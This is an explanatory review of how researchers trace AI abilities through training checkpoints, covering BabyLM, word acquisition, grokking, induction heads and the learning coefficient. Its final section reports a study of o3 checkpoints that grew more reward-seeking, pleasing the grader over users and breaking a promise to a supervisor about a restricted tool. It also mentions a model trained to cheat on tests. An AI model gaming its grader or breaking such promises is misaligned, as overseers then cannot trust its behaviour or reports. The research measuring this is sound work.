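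Counting hours of language makes today's models look like extremely slow learners. At 150 words a minute, a trillion words of training text would take about 111 million hours to say aloud, or more than 12,000 years without a break. But a child gets more from each hour than words, since she can see what people are talking about and get a response when she speaks. Differences in testing could also exaggerate the gap. Frank (2023) points out that models often face complex reasoning tasks, while children usually get simple ones with plenty of support. He recommends making the tests comparable before drawing conclusions about the learners.

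It is also unclear when to start counting a learner's experience. An adult who masters a new video game in ten minutes has spent decades using her eyes and hands, and may have played hundreds of similar games. A model may have read thousands of guides to other games. Testers who count only attempts at the new game ignore this preparation, but if they count everything since birth or the start of training, the result reflects the learner's whole history more than the game.

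These tests would begin as measures, because nobody could have prepared a system for a game that didn't exist. However, the method that Dupoux and colleagues propose for building their learner could easily turn such tests into targets. They would use an outer process, modelled on evolution, to search for a good starting design. Each candidate would live through a simulated lifetime of learning, and the process would look for the design φ that minimises

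L(A₀, …, A_K, B₀, …, B_K),

where A₀ and B₀ are Systems A and B at birth, and A_K and B_K are the same systems at the end of life. This is close to Turing's scheme, with a formula in place of the experimenter's judgement. Because L can depend on the whole lifetime, developers could use it to reward fast learning as well as final ability.

If the search rewarded fast learning of video games, a new video game would no longer be a clean measure of general learning ability. The agent would never have seen that game, but the search would have selected it for learning games of that kind. This resembles training on the test task, except that it happens between lifetimes. Learning a language might still work as a measure, as long as L included nothing similar.

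The search would also take a lot of computation, because the outer process gets only one result from each lifetime. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of simulated lifetimes, each with millions of data points, or trillions in total. They think such fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. Anyone can already run the integration tests, though, by giving an existing agent a new game and counting its attempts.

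### Comparing a system with its own past

Researchers could ask whether a machine can now solve harder problems than it could before, instead of comparing it with people. They would not have to decide what counts as a fair comparison with a child, and the method would also work for abilities that people don't have. Truong and Truong (2026) propose a way to do this in *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings*. They worry that a system may become more efficient at the problems it can already solve while making no progress on harder ones.

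Their test, Workshop World, is a computer-generated environment in which an agent makes objects from raw materials. The agent has to plan a sequence of steps within a budget so that the finished object meets certain requirements. Testers can make a problem harder by increasing the minimum number of steps, the number of requirements, the number of different parts or the amount of hidden information. At each stage of the agent's development, they find the highest difficulty at which it still solves at least 70% of new problems. Truong and Truong call this the progressive difficulty ceiling. The ceiling drift rate is the change in the ceiling divided by the time between the first and last stages:

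drift rate = (last ceiling − first ceiling) / (last time − first time).

They also compare the structure of each solution with that of earlier ones, so testers can tell whether an agent is finding new kinds of solution or reusing old ones.

Although they present this as a way to study trajectories, the drift rate ignores everything between the first stage and the last. Here are the ceilings of two invented agents at four stages:

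| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent Y | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

X's ceiling has stopped rising, which is what Truong and Truong want to detect, but X has the same drift rate as Y. Testers would have to publish the separate ceilings to show the difference.

The ceiling has problems as well. Difficulty in Workshop World consists of four quantities, and Truong and Truong give no rule for combining them, so it isn't clear whether a ten-step problem with two requirements is harder than a five-step problem with six. Chance can also move the ceiling. If an agent's true success rate at some level is 70% and testers give it 50 problems, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. The agent will fall below the threshold in nearly half of such tests, and its ceiling may appear to drop even though the agent hasn't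 changed.

There is little evidence yet that the metrics work. Truong and Truong describe results in which some systems' ceilings rise while others' stay fixed, and illustrate them with two graphs. But they don't name any system they tested, and they leave applying the metrics to actual agents for future work, so their paper is best read as a set of definitions that still need testing.

Workshop World's tasks are meant for testing agents. Testers generate new problems each time and allow one attempt at each, which prevents an agent from memorising answers. But a developer could still train an agent on the test task by generating a million practice problems with the same software.

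### Borrowing the experiments without the trajectory

Some researchers want AI testing to adopt developmental psychologists' methods but don't ask for a record of development. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, argues that these methods can help reveal the representations behind a model's behaviour. He compares the problem to meeting an alien intelligence and wondering whether it shares our concepts. Psychologists have long had to ask such questions about children.

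In a Twitter thread from April 2023, Frank (2023) gave some minimum requirements for claims about a model's mental abilities. A single answer from a model is like one measurement of one person, so researchers need many answers to each question. They also need many questions, because a hundred correct answers to the same question could all be due to a quirk in its wording. Frank asks for at least dozens of each, and says researchers should also vary the instructions, use questions that aren't in the training data and explain why the task is a valid test of the ability.

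His last requirement is a control condition, which keeps everything about a task the same except the thing under study. To test whether a model understands false beliefs, for example, researchers might describe a girl who puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves. Her brother then moves it to a cupboard, and the researchers ask the model where she will look for it. In the control version, somebody photographs the chocolate in the drawer before the brother moves it, and the researchers ask where the chocolate is in the photograph.

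Both questions require the model to keep track of an outdated representation of the world, but only the question about the girl concerns a person's mind. A model that answers correctly about the photograph but not about the girl probably has a specific difficulty with beliefs. If it gets both questions wrong, it may just have trouble following the story. A researcher who asked only about the girl couldn't distinguish these possibilities.

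Melanie Mitchell made a similar case in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version, includes the example of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw small changes in people's expressions. Harder arithmetic questions would not have exposed this, because the questioners would still have known the answers.

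Mitchell also recommends changing a task in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who understands it. Researchers had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote these puzzles with a reordered alphabet or symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and some later GPT models did much worse. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but researchers could repeat the test on any model.

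Asking for reasons as well as answers can show that a score overstates or understates a system's ability. Mitchell's group gave people and three AI models from 2025 puzzles in which they had to work out how one coloured grid turns into another. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules relied on the numbers that the researchers had used to encode the colours and would probably fail if somebody renumbered them, so the score gave the models too much credit. When the models saw the puzzles as images, the score sometimes gave them too little credit, because they stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid after misjudging its size.

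Frank and Mitchell use tasks as measures, which researchers write to decide between explanations and can change when somebody suggests a new explanation. The same kind of task can still become a target for developers. Mitchell's grid puzzles are a simpler version of ARC, an earlier member of the ARC-AGI family, whose organisers offered a $600,000 prize in 2024 for a high enough score. Mitchell thinks AI researchers need more rigorous methods more than they need harder benchmarks. Her approach depends on researchers continuing to invent control questions, because a developer could train on published ones as easily as on any other questions.

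Researchers can follow all of this advice in one session with a finished model, without checkpoints or repeated testing. But it also applies to tracing an ability over time. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Several small models succeeded when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the sentences, but did badly when asked for a judgement. Answering a question about grammar requires more than knowing the grammar, so a researcher who followed a model through training and tested it only by asking would probably conclude that it had learned grammar later than it did.

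## How is an ability traced through a model's training?

Once a language model's training is over, researchers can load the saved checkpoints and test all of them in an afternoon to find out when an ability appeared, whereas finding out when a child learned to add requires somebody to be watching at the time.

Researchers test every checkpoint on the same tasks without changing its weights, plot the scores against the amount of training and fit a smooth curve to the points. The curve shows when an ability began to improve (its onset) and how steeply it rose (its speed), and curves for several abilities show the order in which they appeared. Because models usually change fastest at the start, researchers often space the checkpoints logarithmically, for example after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 training steps.

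Testing a frozen checkpoint doesn't train it, because no algorithm adjusts the weights during the test, whereas the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study practised addition every time the researchers tested them. Researchers can therefore ask a checkpoint as many questions as they like, in any order, including ones nobody had thought of during its training.

Some tests require fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of the task. Researchers fine-tune a copy, so the original checkpoint stays unchanged, but the score then measures how well the model does after the extra training.

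### Minimal pairs and surprisal

Early checkpoints fail most ordinary tests because they can't yet follow a question. Even later on, as Hu and Frank found with small models, a direct question can understate how much grammar a model knows. Researchers therefore often skip the question and look at the probabilities that the model gives to words. The surprisal of a word is

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context),

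measured in bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its parts.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ as little as possible, only one of which is grammatical. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) uses pairs such as "Who did the teacher like?" and "Did the teacher like?", which is ungrammatical because "like" has no object. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best-known collection, BLiMP, has thousands of these pairs.

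Small details of the wording matter. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of "books" and "book" after "I love". Both versions included the full stop, because without it "I love book" could be the start of a grammatical sentence such as "I love book clubs."

Counting right and wrong answers also discards how strongly the model prefers the grammatical sentence. A model that gives that sentence 51% of the pair's combined probability gets the same mark as one that gives it 97%. To see an ability growing, researchers can instead plot the difference in surprisal between the two sentences.

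### When does a model learn a word?

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, used surprisal to give each word an age of acquisition. They trained four models on books and Wikipedia articles. Two predicted a word from the words before it, and two used the words on both sides. They followed 611 words from a standard checklist on which parents report the words their child says.

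For each word, they found up to 512 sentences that the models had not trained on. They averaged the word's surprisal over those sentences at about 200 points during training, most of them early on. If t is the logarithm (base 10) of the number of training steps, the S-shaped curve they fitted, called a sigmoid, can be written as

s(t) = H − (H − L) / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

H and L are the levels at which the curve flattens out, k is its steepness, and m is the point halfway between the two levels.

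An untrained model with a vocabulary of 30,000 words gives each word a probability of about 1/30,000, which is a surprisal of about 14.9 bits. Suppose the surprisal of "walk" eventually falls to 4.9 bits. Chang and Bergen would set the threshold halfway, at 9.9 bits, and define the age of acquisition as the step at which the fitted curve crosses it. If the curve flattens out at exactly 14.9 and 4.9, it crosses the threshold at t = m. If m were 3.5, the model would have acquired "walk" after about 3,200 steps.

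The value m is unreliable for some words because the fitted curve sometimes flattens out at absurd levels. For the word "for" in one model, H came out at more than 156,000 bits, although the surprisal never exceeded about 15. The midpoint of that curve implied that the model had learned the word about a quarter of a billionth of the way into its first training step.

A surprisal of 9.9 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so a model can "acquire" a word without predicting it well. The threshold also varies by word, and one whose surprisal never falls below 10.9 bits has a threshold of 12.9, or about 1 in 7,600. Chang and Bergen tried other thresholds, from 10% to 90% of the way down, and nearly every effect they report kept the same direction.

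For children, the measure was the age at which half of them say a word, according to parents' reports. The models' measure also has a 50% threshold, but that threshold applies to how far a single model's predictions have improved.

Here is how five properties of a word were related to when learners acquired it:

| Property of the word | Four language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier in all four | Earlier |
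| Found in longer sentences | Later in three | Later |
| More letters | Earlier in all four | Later |
| More concrete | No clear effect | Earlier |
| Part of speech | In two models, nouns and function words came after verbs and adjectives | Nouns first, function words last |
| Variation explained by all five | 92–95% | 43% |

Function words, which are grammatical words like "if" and "the", are common, so the models learned many of them first, along with pronouns. Children's first words, by contrast, include "mommy", "ball" and "woof". The effect of word length is odd because the models had no information about spelling. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words may be harder to predict because they tend to have more meanings.

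Frequency alone explained at least 91% of the variation in the models but only about 1% in children. Chang and Bergen conclude that children rely much less on the statistics of language and more on what they see, do and share with other people.

The gap may be partly due to measurement. The researchers could count how often each word occurred in the models' training text, but for children they had to use recordings of other families. The threshold also favours common words. If a model predicts from word frequency alone, a word that makes up 1% of the text has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, which is already below the threshold. The model would therefore count as having acquired the word before it had learned anything about when to use it.

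The models did go through a stage like this. Their predictions first moved towards the frequencies of individual words, then towards the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring words, before using more of the context. The first stage made predictions worse for rare words such as "lollipop". If a word occurs once in a million words, a model that has learned only its frequency gives it a surprisal of 19.9 bits, compared with 14.9 before training.

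A single sigmoid can't describe a curve that pauses partway. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) found pauses at about the level that a word's frequency predicts, so it fitted two joined sigmoids. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) notes that there is no widely agreed measure of word learning in these models. But versions of Chang and Bergen's approach remain in use. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) applies one to models that see a scene before and after an action and then predict the words that describe it.

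A word's final surprisal cannot replace checkpoints, because it gives only a rough idea of the order in which a model learned words of similar frequency. Final surprisal correlates strongly with when the model learned a word (0.88 to 0.92), but mostly because both depend on frequency. After Chang and Bergen adjusted for frequency, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46.

### BabyLM

BabyLM is a yearly contest, first held in 2023, in which teams train language models on about as many words as a child hears. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The organisers rounded this up to a limit of 100 million words for the main "Strict" track. The "Strict-Small" track allows 10 million, about as many as a child hears in the first two to five years. Llama 2,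 a leading openly available model when the contest began, was trained on trillions of words.

The organisers supply a collection of text that teams can use or replace. Speech addressed to children made up about 5% of it in 2023 and now makes up more than a quarter. The rest includes film subtitles, children's stories and Wikipedia articles in simple English.

In 2023, the contest included an optional test that used surprisal to predict the age at which children acquire words. It converted a finished model's average surprisal for each word into an age in months and compared this with the average age at which children acquire the word. The organisers' best baseline was off by about two months, which is hard to judge without knowing how large the error would be if someone guessed the same age for every word. The test also used only the finished model, so it didn't trace anything through training.

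Since 2025, teams have had to submit checkpoints too. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) requires one after every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. These totals include repeated passes through the same text, which the organisers also began to limit that year. A Strict model therefore has 28 checkpoints, and a Strict-Small model, which stops at 100 million words, has 19. If the 28 were evenly spaced, the first would come after about 36 million words, which is at least five years of a child's experience.

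The organisers count words instead of tokens because, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a participant's report, explains, one word can become several tokens.

The word-learning test now follows Chang and Bergen. It tracks each word's surprisal across the checkpoints, fits a sigmoid to estimate when the model acquired the word, and correlates these ages of acquisition with children's. If the model learned words in the same order as children, the correlation would be strongly positive. But the test sentences come from web pages, so a model could predict "bib" well in parents' speech and still predict it badly in an online shop's product description.

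### What the contests found

Fifteen teams entered 32 models in 2025. The organisers gave separate prizes for performance on language tasks and for "human-likeness", an average that includes the word-learning test. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, show that the prizes in the Strict-Small track went to very different models:

| Strict-Small model | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
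|---|---|---|
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (language winner) | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| MoEP (human-likeness winner) | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 49.1 | 19.8 |

MoEP did particularly well on word learning. In the Strict track, the winner for human-likeness scored 20.4, while one of the organisers' baselines scored 26.5.

Abilities changed in different ways across the checkpoints. Scores on BLiMP rose steadily with training. In another test, models had to form the past tense of made-up verbs such as "veed", and the organisers compared the results with people's choices. Scores didn't change for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to rise. When models had to keep track of which objects were in which boxes, scores in the Strict track started high, fell and recovered. Predictions of how long people take to read each word had no strong relationship with training.

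The word-learning scores look unreliable. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven versions of one pre-trained model that differ only in their fine-tuning. Four scored between −76 and −81, which would mean that they learned words in nearly the opposite order to children, and the other three scored exactly zero.

A scoring rule may explain the zeros. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which describes entries to the 2026 contest, says that a correlation counts as zero if it isn't statistically significant. If the same rule applied in 2025, small changes to a model could have moved its correlation across the significance threshold. But a correlation of about −0.8 is close to that threshold only when it comes from six or seven words, and with hundreds of words it would be far past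 it. So either the test obtained usable ages for very few words, or fine-tuning changed the results in some less obvious way.

Swings this large can affect the prizes. If the human-likeness score is an average of five tests, a change of 80 points in one of them moves the average by 16 points, which is more than MoEP's lead of less than 12 points over the GPT-2 baseline.

The 2026 contest kept the two limits on text, the checkpoint rule and the word-learning test. It also added a track for models that learn from English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the word-learning test under human-likeness, alongside the prediction of reading times. Its models learn how to divide words into pieces, so the standard tools couldn't read their probabilities and the team had to write its own software.

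The best entry in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* ranked sixth of 55 when the paper was written. Another model from the same project scored 0.00 on word learning, while the official GPT-2 baseline scored −11.58. The new model scored higher because its correlation wasn't significantly negative, but it showed no reliable similarity to children. Such results would be easier to interpret if the organisers reported the correlation itself and the number of words used to calculate it.

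### Larger models with public checkpoints

Researchers can also trace abilities in models that others have trained. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues did this with Pythia and with OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They chose 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints and tested versions of the model with between 70 million and 12 billion weights.

Their tests of word forms, like the one with "I love books", produced a curve with three parts. In Pythia, the probabilities stayed roughly steady at first. The correct forms began to pull ahead before the model had seen 100 million tokens, and the gap levelled off somewhere between 1 and 10 billion tokens. By the end, both Pythia and OLMo 3 gave the correct form about 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect one.

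The researchers also examined embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. They measured how similar each word's embedding at a checkpoint was to its embedding at the end of training. In Pythia, the embeddings began to approach their final values only after a billion tokens and settled after 100 billion. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models master the forms of words before their meanings.

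The conclusion may be right, but the two measurements aren't equivalent. One records whether the model gets something correct, and the other records how close the model is to its final state. Every embedding has to match its final state by the last checkpoint, even if the model has learned the meaning badly, so the settling point may depend on how long training lasts. Pythia's embeddings settled at about 100 billion of 300 billion tokens and OLMo 3's at about 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion, both about a third of the way through training. If understanding a word required a fixed amount of text, we would not expect OLMo 3 to need 20 times as much as Pythia. A better comparison would test the meanings directly, for example by checking whether the model gives "a giraffe is an animal" a higher probability than "a giraffe is a vegetable".

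Public checkpoints also let researchers alter a model's internal state and see how its output changes. Desai and Nair used a BabyLM model to study sentences in which a word has moved from its usual place, such as "who" in "Who did the teacher like?" They looked for a direction in the model's internal state that represents the moved word, then transferred that part of the state from a sentence with a moved word to one without. If they had found the right direction, the model should become less likely to continue with "him" and more likely to end the question. They repeated this at checkpoints from 1 million to 100 million words to see when the representation appeared, and concluded that the model needed far more text than children do.

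This is stronger evidence than a surprisal curve alone, because two checkpoints could get the same minimal pairs right for different reasons. Researchers can check for this by altering the internal state.

### What else shapes the curve

Few developers publish checkpoints. The companies with the strongest models don't release even those models' final weights, so outsiders have to study smaller models and hope that larger ones develop similarly. Published sets of checkpoints can also have gaps. OLMo 3's developers haven't released its earliest checkpoints, so Shirin Abkenar and colleagues couldn't see when the model started to learn word forms.

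Storage requirements are modest by comparison. At two bytes per weight, a copy of the largest Pythia model takes up 24 gigabytes, and 154 copies about 3.7 terabytes. Testing every copy also multiplies the computing needed. To reduce it, the BabyLM organisers test intermediate checkpoints on only 20% of the questions, which makes those points on the curve noisier than the last one.

Interpreting the curves is harder because developers change the training during a run. They usually raise the step size at the start and lower it towards the end. Lowering it can itself improve scores, so a late rise may be due more to the schedule than to the training text. One of the BabyLM baselines was also trained on progressively longer passages, with 128 tokens for the first 60% of its steps, then 256 and finally 512. If its ability to follow long stories improved just after the 60% mark, the longer passages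 would be an obvious explanation.

The order of the text matters for the same reason. OLMo 3 trained first on general text, then on material meant to improve reasoning, and then on long documents. A jump in its reasoning scores during the second stage would mainly reflect when its developers introduced that material. Many BabyLM teams start with easier text. If a team puts speech to children first and encyclopaedia articles last, its model will probably learn "doggie" before "parliament", and its word-learning score may improve because the team chose a childlike order.

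Researchers can separate these influences by training the same model several times, changing only the order of the text or the step size. An ability that appears at about the same point in every run probably doesn't depend on those choices. This would be extremely expensive for a model trained on trillions of tokens, but a university team can afford it with 10 million words. Models of BabyLM's size are therefore useful for checking whether a curve found in a single large model is likely to be a result of its training schedule.

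## What has training history shown that the final score did not?

Old checkpoints are worth testing only if they reveal something that the last one doesn't. Many researchers ignore them. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in biology, notes that researchers typically train a model several times from different random starting points, then report only its best or average performance. This can hide the "hot stove effect", in which one bad experience with an option makes a learner avoid it from then on. Two agents might get the same final score even though one explored an option properly and the other gave up on it after a single unlucky attempt.

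But you could also find this difference without the training history, by testing both finished agents in a setting where the neglected option is best. Many claims about the value of training history have the same weakness.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) on tables of arithmetic. One task was division on a 97-hour clock, where 3 divided by 2 is 50 because 50 × 2 is 100, which is three hours past 97. They trained a network on half of the table's 9,312 entries, with each number written as an arbitrary symbol, and tested it on the other half.

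Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the training examples right. It showed almost no ability on examples outside the training set until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of those right. This late generalisation is called "grokking". Anyone who had stopped training after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

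Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked inside a similar network that had learned addition on a 113-hour clock. They found that it represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations. They then measured how much the network relied on this method at earlier checkpoints. In one test, they deleted the rotations from its calculations and checked how much worse it did on the training examples.

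The rotations began to matter after about 1,400 rounds of training, but the test error didn't start to fall sharply until about 9,400. In between, the network was building a general method while still relying partly on memorised answers. It then discarded those answers, and its test results improved suddenly.

Later work showed that the long delay depends on the set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) nearly removed it by starting the network with smaller weights, and produced a delay in recognising handwritten digits by starting with unusually large ones. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on a much smaller set of examples, and it went back to memorising.

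Testing a finished network on new examples shows whether it can divide, and the training history adds nothing to that answer. The history matters more to someone deciding whether to continue training. An ordinary learning curve would have been misleading here, because it was flat for tens of thousands of steps. The internal measurements would have been more useful, but Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already analyzed the finished network's internal workings.

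### Induction heads

Language models can use earlier text to predict what comes next. If an article mentions "Ngozi Okafor" and later says "Ngozi", a good model predicts "Okafor" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced much of this ability to two kinds of attention head, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. The first kind adds information to each token about the one before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Ngozi". When "Ngozi" appears again, the second kind, called an induction head, uses that mark to find "Okafor" and copy it as the prediction for the next token.

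Researchers trained 34 models and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that the difference was less than 0.15 nats (units of loss) early in training and about 0.4 after an abrupt change between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high late in the passage as near its beginning.

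Every model with at least two layers went through this change, and induction heads formed at the same time. Models with one layer did not, which makes sense because the second kind of head needs the output of the first. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single layer could do both jobs, one-layer models went through the change too. In small models, removing the induction heads after training greatly reduced the ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the change.

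That coincidence only partly identified the heads that models use to learn from a prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed different heads from 12 trained language models and tested whether the models could still learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Removing function vector heads, which represent the task as a whole, hurt this ability more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. The earlier study measured how well models predicted the 500th token, which may not use the same mechanism as learning a task from examples.

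Removing heads was a better way to find out which ones a finished model needs than watching them form. But by studying checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt found that many of the function vector heads had started out as induction heads, which no test of the finished models would have revealed. They suggested that the simpler induction mechanism may help a model learn the more complex one. To confirm this, researchers would have to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function vector heads still appeared.

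An ability can also disappear before training ends. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of images and labels. A model could find the right label by looking back through the sequence or by remembering it from training. The models often learned to look back, then stopped being able to as they came to rely on memory, even though their loss kept falling. A test of the final model would show that it couldn't look back, but only tests of earlier checkpoints would show that it once could. A developer who wanted the ability could use an earlier checkpoint or change the training to preserve it.

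### Looking for stages inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people need to do this even for networks they built, because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Developmental interpretability applies the same methods to checkpoints to find out how the internal parts form, compete and replace one another. Kendiukhov describes research in which models learning new facts quickly formed a rough, inefficient pathway for recalling them, then refined it over a longer period without changing its layout much.

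Researchers need to know where in training to look. One guide is the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Suppose someone nudges a checkpoint's weights at random. Some networks can tolerate many kinds of nudge without doing noticeably worse, while others need their weights to be set precisely. The coefficient, written λ, measures this precision. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the checkpoint's, then for small ε,

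V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant. (The full formula has an extra factor that changes slowly with ε.)

If a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + b², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just a², b doesn't matter, so the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's by only 10. Both networks have two weights, but the second has a lower coefficient because its loss depends on only one of them.

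No one can compute V(ε) directly for a language model, so Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) estimate λ by sampling:

λ̂ = (n / ln n) × (average loss at nearby settings − loss at the checkpoint).

Here n is the number of training examples. With a million examples, n / ln n is about 72,400, so if the sampled settings have a loss 0.001 higher on average, the estimate is about 72.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model. It rose steeply at first, dipped slightly between about 6,500 and 8,500 steps, and then rose again. The loss fell smoothly during the dip, so the loss curve showed no sign of a change. When they examined the checkpoints, they found that the model was forming heads that mark each token with the one before it, which are the first half of the induction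 mechanism. The induction heads formed in the next stage.

A researcher could have found both kinds of head in the finished model without using any checkpoints. The coefficient showed that the heads formed in two steps and when each step began. This would be much more useful to someone trying to change what a model learns than to someone who only wants to know what it can do.

Sometimes the coefficient mostly confirms what is already visible. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trained agents in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares. The coefficient rose in steps, each time as the agents' regret, the gap between their reward and the best possible reward, fell sharply. This supports the theory that such agents move from simple strategies to more complex ones, but a graph of regret would have been enough to show the stages.

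The method is hard to apply to large models. Hoogland and colleagues' language model had about three million weights, whereas the largest Pythia model has 12 billion. Estimating the coefficient requires many samples around every checkpoint. Each sample takes about as much computation as a training step, and the result can depend on how far the sampling moves from the checkpoint. The theory also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which isn't true halfway through training.

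A more basic difficulty is that λ is one number for the whole network. A large model learns many things at once, so one mechanism might become simpler while another becomes more complex, leaving λ unchanged. Researchers can estimate λ for separate parts of a network, but then they have to decide which parts to examine.

Kendiukhov compares studying a finished model to performing an autopsy and argues that studying how a model develops could let developers intervene before a dangerous ability forms. That would be an advantage over any final test, but the studies of grokking and induction heads don't yet show that it's possible, because the researchers mostly identified the important mechanism first and then traced its origins.

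### Did o3 learn to please its grader?

In 2026, researchers used checkpoints to study a model's motives instead of its abilities. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often assigns the rewards. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model of either kind behaves the same way and gets the same score.

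A well-known experiment shows the problem in a simpler agent. The agent got a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Testers can expose this by moving the coin, but to run a similar test on a language model, they would have to change what it believes about its grader.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve abilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints were not the version OpenAI released. The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of documents they had generated, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader and some other party preferred.

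They began with harmless matters of programming style. One copy learned that the grader liked list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) while users preferred for-loops, which do the same job in more lines. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure was

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the grader dislikes them.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

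The experiment depends on the two parties disagreeing. In early trials, the researchers taught models about only one party, and the models tended to assume that the others agreed with it. A model that switched to comprehensions might therefore have been trying to please users. The researchers also put the preferences in documents instead of the prompt, because models sometimes recognise a stated preference as a test and answer accordingly.

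The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, averages the results over 14 coding evaluations and three features of style. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described.

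The researchers then used a conflict with higher stakes. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the opposite. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
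|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, which gives the two gaps standard errors of roughly 4 and 3 points, so sampling error can't explain the difference between them. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its level before the extra training, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often, so the gap is more informative than either percentage alone.

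There is good evidence that the method can detect reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of the same model to cheat on tests. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

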